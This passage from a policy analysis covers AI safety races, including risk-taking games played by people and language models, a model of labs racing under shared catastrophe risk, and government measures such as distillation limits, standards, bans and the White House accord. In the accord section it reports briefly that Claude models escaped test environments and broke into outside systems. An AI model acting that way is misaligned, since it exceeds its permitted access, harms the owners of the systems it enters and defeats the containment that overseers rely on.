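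Always Safe is never stable. A rival that chooses Unsafe once and then plays Safe stays half a step ahead for the whole game and wins. Over nine rounds, its risk of a setback is only 10%, even at the 90% cap. Conditionally Safe falls half a step behind an unsafe rival and never catches up, so it never wins against that rival and never faces a setback. It does well at high risk because following can then earn more than winning.

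With reliable copying, the model predicts that players choose Unsafe about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three caps, but people chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. To fit the data, the researchers had to make copying almost random. In the best-fitting version, a player who sees another strategy earn 50 more points adopts it 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the two had earned the same. Players also try a random strategy 5% of the time. With this much randomness, all four strategies remain common, so the fit is only weak evidence that people follow any of them.

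### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game, and compared the first five rounds with the human data:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

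People and the models differed more than the averages show. A computer program sorted the games into eleven patterns of play. People used all eleven, while GPT-5-nano used mainly three cautious ones. Claude Opus 5 responded to the payoffs far more than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the 10% cap and almost never at the 90% cap. The best predictor of the next move was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, and the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano.

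The researchers also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that trailing encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues warn that this reversal may arise because choosing Unsafe often makes a player more likely to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's choices varied very little with its position.

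It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because the researchers tested understanding only in a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs 17% of the time.

In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) suggest using language models to simulate the decisions of AI companies. They also list open-source versus proprietary development as a subject for future evolutionary models. The race results suggest that the results of such a simulation would depend heavily on its set-up. Among models that received a full range of risk descriptions, changing the description from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

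### Why real firms could behave differently

In both experiments, a player can fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than its rival. Open-weight developers, however, are behind mainly because they have fewer chips and started later, so a trailing developer may not have been more careful than the leader. Followers in the AI industry also copy the leader to catch up, which players in the experiments cannot do.

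In the game, cutting corners always increases speed by 50%. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for a real developer, and it probably varies with the kind of safety work. Z.AI's two-week delay to test GLM-5.3 was short compared with the months between its models. Real developers also face customers, investors, regulators and courts, while the participants had at most a few pounds at stake and could harm only themselves.

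The tendency to match a rival's last move is the result most likely to carry over to real AI developers, because people do the same in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. If it does, when one developer visibly cuts safety, others could follow, whether that developer is leading or trailing.

### A prize and a shared hazard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the speed of development instead of a choice between safe and unsafe. Three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between capability research and customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so if the pace is slower, the labs know more about safety when they reach each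 level of capability.

The labs go faster than they would if they decided together, for two reasons. The first is that, at the end, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning it. If all three labs arrive together, each has a 33% chance. A lab that arrives a year before two equal rivals has a 55% chance.

The other force is the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but each lab considers only its own loss, so it counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates.

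With Gan's numbers, arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% of a lab's expected payoff because the money comes sooner, and another 2.5% because the lab is more likely to win the prize. Since the lab counts a third of the hazard, it accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule for all three labs, delay doesn't change any lab's chance of winning, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by just 0.25%.

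| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If the labs instead kept competing for the prize but counted all the hazard they created, they would spend 3.1% on capability research and the probability of catastrophe would be 33%. Either change alone would slow them considerably, because the hazard externality triples the effect of the prize.

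If one lab alone slowed to the common rule's pace, the effect would be much smaller. Its two rivals would reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. If every lab instead raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the probability would fall only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

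All these figures describe an assumed scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The first row of the table therefore restates the assumptions, and only the other two rows are results of the model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the common rule would lower it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that chance were below about 12%, or the takeoff period shorter than about 13 months, no contest of this kind could lead labs to spend half their computing power on capability research.

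The common rule would also almost completely halt capability research for years. Labs appear to lose little from this, partly because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule gives a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47% probability of catastrophe.

### Publishing every finding at once

In the same model, if each racing lab published all its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule, even without that rule. They would share one frontier, so a discovery by one would advance all three equally, and research would no longer improve a lab's chance of winning the prize.

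Publishing findings also removes the hazard externality. When findings are private, a lab gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but counts only a third of the added hazard. When findings are shared, a lab doing a third of the research moves the common arrival date by only a third as much, so the benefit and the hazard shrink in the same proportion. Each lab then weighs them as the whole industry would, and accepts a month's delay if it cuts the hazard by 0.25%. If the contest were removed but findings stayed private, the labs would still spend 0.33% on capability research instead of 0.06%.

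This is the free-rider problem from the copying game. If imitators in that game could copy immediately and in full (θ = 1), the share of innovators in the base case would fall from 75% to 60%, because firms gain less from research that everyone can use. Less innovation is a loss in the copying game, but Gan counts it as a gain because faster research brings more danger.

The result concerns only speed. Gan keeps the safety share at 5% and assumes that the labs' businesses and the prize are worth as much as before. In practice, customers might pay very little for a model that any competitor could reproduce on the same day, and the labs could then struggle to fund safety research.

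### How open-weight releases differ

Gan says real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what labs publish.

Most measured lags between frontier and open-weight models are between two and ten months. If every finding reached the other labs after three months, no lab could stay more than three months ahead. With Gan's numbers, a three-month lead over two equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to about 39%, compared with 55% for a year's lead. The largest possible gain from racing would therefore be much smaller, but the first month of a lead would be worth as much as before, so labs would still have a reason to compete for it.

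The more serious difference is that Gan's result requires the leading labs to share their findings, whereas most open-weight models come from followers. Anthropic and OpenAI can study what Moonshot and Z.AI release but keep much of their own research private, so they keep competing with each other however many followers publish.

A model's weights also contain only part of what its developer has learned. Others can use the model and build on it, but the weights without the data recipe don't fully show how to make a better one. Private research into things like data recipes can still produce a lead, so labs still have a reason to hurry.

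The labs in Gan's argument are all in one country, whereas the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and the leading frontier developers are American. If American labs published everything and Chinese labs kept some findings to themselves, the American lead would shrink, but the race would continue. If both published everything at once, the argument could in principle apply to all of them, but each side would need to trust that the other was withholding nothing.

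### Falling behind or full openness

Fernández Domingos and Han's title suggests that followers will cut safety because they trail. Gan predicts that full openness would slow everyone down. Both can be true, because they describe different conditions:

| | Followers cut safety to catch up | Openness slows every lab |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals receive | Some findings or finished models, after a delay | All capability findings, at once |
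| Who publishes | Mainly followers, or nobody | Every leading lab |
| Can a lab get ahead? | Yes, by taking more risk | No |
| Reward for arriving first | Large | Irrelevant, because all arrive together |

A short lag and no lag can have opposite effects on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader whose advantage shrinks to almost nothing takes almost no precautions, because the second team could overtake it by taking slightly more risk. In Gan's open world the labs are also level, but they can be patient because no amount of risk would put any of them ahead. Partial copying could discourage precautions by keeping rivals close together while still leaving them a prize to race for.

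Today's open-weight releases are closer to the conditions in the left column, but trailing will not necessarily make followers careless. A follower that plans to sell a cheaper model three months later is not trying to win the race, so it gains little by taking risks to release it a few weeks sooner. It may still spend too little on safety because it lacks money or because the harm falls on others. Falling behind should put the most pressure on developers that are close to the lead and believe first place will soon be worth a great deal, such as a frontier developer that has just lost the lead.

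The case for openness also depends on the kind of danger. The danger Gan considers is that labs lose control of their own AI, and slower research makes that less likely. If the main danger is that criminals use AI to attack software or make weapons, immediate publication would give them each new capability as soon as a lab discovered it, and a slower race might not make up for that.

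## Measures that would change safety spending or the mix

A government that wants more safety work can make copying harder, require the work, pay for it, or forbid some kinds of release. Each option changes a different quantity in the copying game. In the table's starting version, every innovator spends 1 on safety, imitators spend nothing, and the other numbers are the same as in the base case. Each row makes one change to that version, after which the shares of innovators and imitators settle again.

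| Measure | What changes | Share of innovators | Average safety spending per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 62.5% | 0.63 |
| Limits on distillation | θ falls from 0.8 to 0.7 | 71% | 0.71 |
| Standard for every firm | Imitators also pay 1 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Stricter standard for frontier developers only | Innovators pay 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Public funding of innovators' safety work | The government pays their 1 | 75% | 0.75 |
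| Public support for followers | Imitators receive 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| A ban that ends imitation | Only innovators remain | 100% | 1.00 |

Two standards can produce the same average amount of safety work but very different industries. A standard for every firm gives every model the same safety work. Under the stricter standard for frontier developers, half the firms do twice as much and the other half do none, so anyone who wants a model without safeguards can get one from the firms that do none.

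### Limits on distillation

If nobody pays for safety, lowering θ from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the share of innovators from 75% to about 86%. If an innovation loses 5% of its value a month, that change in θ means followers take about seven months to catch up instead of four and a half. Limits on distillation probably couldn't add that much delay, because followers can distil from open-weight models instead, and Epoch AI thinks distillation closes only part of the gap in computing power.

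Even if limits on distillation worked, nothing would make innovators spend the gain on safety. In the base case the gain does not last, because more firms innovate until everyone earns what they earned before. With erosion at 0.3 and a safety cost of 1, earnings rise slightly, from 3.2 to 3.5, but an innovator would still save 1 by dropping its safety work. The limits therefore increase safety spending only if innovators already pay for safety for some other reason. They also have a drawback, since a follower that cannot train on Claude's answers cannot pick up Claude's caution from them.

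Anthropic's terms of use already forbid competitors from training on its models' outputs, and the company is adding technical barriers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes "preserved thinking", a feature introduced in October that restricts customers from editing conversation history. The restriction makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning in a form useful for training, but it also limits customers who edit histories for ordinary reasons.

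The US government has made accusations but has done little about them. By mid-October, according to Zhou, it had not added any Chinese company to the Entity List over distillation, and the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on it. The Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Z.AI was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3, so a listing does not stop a company from releasing weights.

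In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report recommending imposing costs on "illicit extraction". The committees found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. They also found that American firms help supply Chinese developers' training data, and blocking fraudulent Claude accounts would not affect that trade.

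Opponents worry that a crackdown would also restrict ordinary research. The July industry letter in defence of open models made this point. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign it. OpenAI did, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), and accused Moonshot two months later. OpenAI's two positions are compatible, but a law would have to distinguish legitimate distillation from misappropriation.

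### Standards and who has to meet them

A standard that binds only frontier developers shifts the mix towards imitators, but one that costs imitators more than innovators can shift it the other way. Suppose a standard costs an innovator 1 and an imitator 2, perhaps because safeguards that survive the release of the weights are harder to build. The share of innovators then rises to 87.5%. With erosion at 0.3, each innovator earns 4.4, compared with 3.8 if the standard costs everyone 1.

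A frontier developer can therefore profit from a strict standard that it also has to meet. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, call this regulatory capture. The arithmetic supports their view of the motive, but it can't be used to judge whether the standard is worth having, because the payoffs exclude the harm that a dangerous model does to outsiders.

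A standard that applies above a fixed level of capability covers followers a few months after frontier developers, once their models reach that level. If it instead covers only the most capable models of the day, followers might never have to comply, because frontier models will have improved by the time followers match the current ones.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, identifies general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" mainly by the computing power used to train them. It presumes a model poses such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, so the most powerful open-weight models face the same safety duties as closed ones.

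A threshold of this kind can miss a follower that trains efficiently. Suppose a frontier model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and distillation lets a follower match it with a quarter as many. The copy would fall below the threshold that the original exceeds. The European Commission could still designate the copy based on its capabilities, but someone would have to notice it first.

The Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. As adopted, it allows the Commission to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from August 2026. A €15 million fine would be large for a company with as little revenue as Z.AI, but fines may be hard to collect from a company with no staff or assets in Europe. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would not affect copies that people have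 already downloaded.

In June, an American government order led Anthropic to disable Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the order was an export control requiring a licence before any foreign person, even one inside the United States, could use the models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if they apply at the right points in the supply chain. Advanced chips are the obvious place to apply them, since a government can stop a shipment of chips but not a download of model weights.

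Releasing a model's weights also changes which requirements are worth imposing. The House Homeland Security Committee says that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. Requiring built-in refusals therefore does little to stop a determined attacker. Requiring testing before release can do more, because the developer can still decide not to publish. No new rule affects models that have already been released. The committees cite break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

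Governments can also put pressure on customers at home. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a disclosure rule that would apply to companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. The rule would be hard to enforce, because people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. In the copying game, disclosure lowers θ if customers avoid Chinese models. The rule would reward safety only if companies also had to disclose the models' safety test results, because disclosing only a model's country of origin would help American followers whether or not they were careful.

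### Paying for safety research

Public funding can remove the disadvantage of paying for safety if the government pays specifically for safety work. A general subsidy to frontier developers would increase their number, but each could spend the money on something else.

Publicly funding safety research that every firm can use avoids having to choose between frontier developers and followers. When frontier developers pay 2 for safety and followers apply the published methods for 1, the share of frontier developers is 62.5%. If a public fund pays for the research instead, every firm pays 1 and the share returns to 75%. Followers get the research free either way, but frontier developers no longer pay for it.

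Competing companies have little reason to set up such a fund themselves, because those that don't contribute also benefit. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did set up a small one, the AI Safety Fund, through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Together with several philanthropists, they committed just over $10 million to it, while a single leading model costs many times that.

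Competition law could complicate closer cooperation. Gan notes that the US Justice Department weighs the benefits of qualifying joint research ventures and standard-setting against any harm to competition. An agreement to share safety research should be easier to defend than one that affects prices or output.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks companies have stronger private reasons to pay for safety than this analysis allows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals adopt published safety methods and feel pressure to match good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

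If Amodei is right, safety work attracts talent that a company would otherwise have to pay more for, much as it brings in revenue when customers prefer safer models. But the evidence is his account of his own company, and the pressure works only on developers that compete for the same people, so it should affect OpenAI more than Moonshot. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

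Better safety research may make developers go faster. In Gan's model of the race, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. But they would raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the probability would fall only to 66%. This would cancel about a quarter of the improvement, so the research would still be well worth funding.

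### Banning open weights

A ban on publishing weights would not end imitation, because a follower could keep copying and sell access through its own servers, as Alibaba does with Qwen 3.6 Plus. The last row of the table, in which imitation ends altogether, is therefore an extreme case. A ban would, however, let regulators order monitoring and withdrawal, at least for companies within their reach.

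American officials considered a narrower measure in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 revived the idea of keeping American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials were looking at combining regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and security warnings to discourage use without banning it outright. The year before, the Commerce Department had examined putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List.

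In the base case, imitators survive only if θ is above 0.6, so a ban that cost them more than a quarter of their revenue would eliminate them. But if the ban cut θ to 0.5 and each imitator received 2 from a government or another business, 20% of firms would still imitate. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. These developers could also sell to the rest of the world, and criminals would keep using their models despite the ban.

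American start-ups were among the strongest opponents. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 of them, said a ban would threaten the existence of hundreds of companies that use open models (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*). According to Axios, researchers and advocates of open models say that science and competition need broad access to AI. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), published in a state-run Chinese newspaper, quotes experts who say that restrictions would expose American weaknesses without halting China's progress.

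Anthropic did not want a ban either. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government builds the most powerful AI and uses it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether the model is open or whether American businesses use it.

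Supporters of open models fear that power will be concentrated in a few American companies, while Amodei fears its concentration in governments such as China's. A ban on Chinese models would increase those companies' power and do little to limit that of the governments.

They disagree more directly about safety. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei rejected the industry letter's claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. Anthropic's answer is to test for such capabilities before release instead of assuming that attack or defence has the advantage. Testing seems the better policy here, because developers can fix a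 software flaw within weeks of finding it, while a vaccine takes much longer.

According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Zhou describes the policy by October as a mixture of technical defences, procurement bans and support for American open models. The House committees recommend both punishing illicit extraction and building an American open-weight alternative. In the copying game, these two policies can work against each other. Lowering θ to 0.7 raises the share of innovators, but a subsidy of 2 to each imitator more than cancels the gain. With both changes and no safety costs, the share is 57%, below the 75% in the base case. The subsidy could still be good for safety if the new imitators are American companies bound by American rules.

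China could also end the supply of open models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, asks Amodei to support the opposite of a ban: a law that would require companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold, an engineer, expects the law to slow development. In the copying game, it would push θ towards 1 and probably raise erosion. With θ = 1 and erosion at 0.5, only 20% of firms innovate.

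But the law would exempt internal and research models, so a company could keep its best model private and use it to build the next one. Gan's argument that openness slows a race depends on companies sharing every capability finding immediately, which this law would not require. The law would also make it impossible to withdraw a dangerous capability once a company had released it to customers.

### The White House accord

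On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each promises four layers of protection:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
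- an internal team that checks the controls
- an external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The controls also have to prevent models from breaking into outside systems. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models did this after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI have also reported incidents.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to a deadline of 31 December for each to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January, and the companies aim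 to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord does not bind most followers. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that all six signatories are American, so none of the Chinese companies that make the strongest open-weight models has signed. Neither has Amazon, which makes the strongest American one. The accord does cover Meta, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, which all release some open-weight models, but they cannot monitor a model once it is running on someone else's computers.

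The accord should shift the mix towards followers only slightly, because auditors and committees are cheap compared with training. If they cost 1% of an innovator's revenue, the share of innovators falls from 75% to about 74%. The companies have therefore given up little by signing without their Chinese rivals. They would give up much more by delaying a model when an auditor told them to, but the accord does not require them to do so.

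The accord allows the four layers to be made law later. Such a law could bind American followers like Amazon and Reflection, and foreign ones to the extent that they do business in the United States.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes these as regulations for all frontier AI companies and reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

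Whether such a law would bind followers depends on what counts as "frontier". If it means the few companies with the best models, an American follower could release a model as capable as the leader of a few months earlier without an assessment. Amodei's July proposal more clearly included followers, because it called for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls that position defensible in principle, with a reservation about well-capitalised frontier developers. Anthropic can bear a fixed testing cost more easily than a start-up can, so public funding of the tests would answer part of the objection.

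Amodei proposes other measures for followers in China. In September he proposed that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In July he asked for tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment and for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. These measures would slow followers without making them safer. If they doubled a lag of four and a half months, the share of innovators in the copying game would rise from 75% to 94%. Amodei's stated reason is national security, but Anthropic would also gain commercially. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, has opposed Amodei on China and open models all year, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026).

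The speed limit could slow followers even if it doesn't apply to them, because a developer that can only copy slows down when the frontier does. Parekh reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the limit to itself.

Slower frontier releases may even help the companies that have to comply. Suppose an innovation then loses value at 4% a month instead of 5%. With a lag of four and a half months, the copying fraction rises from 0.80 to 0.84, which favours imitators. But each innovation also earns money for longer, so an innovator's total revenue rises from 10 to 12.5. If its costs stay the same, the share of innovators rises from 75% to 81%.

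This works only as long as followers depend on the leaders. A company like DeepSeek, which also makes its own advances, could use the delay to catch up and then move ahead. The more the law slowed American frontier developers, the more necessary it would be to have an agreement that also covered the Chinese companies about to overtake them.
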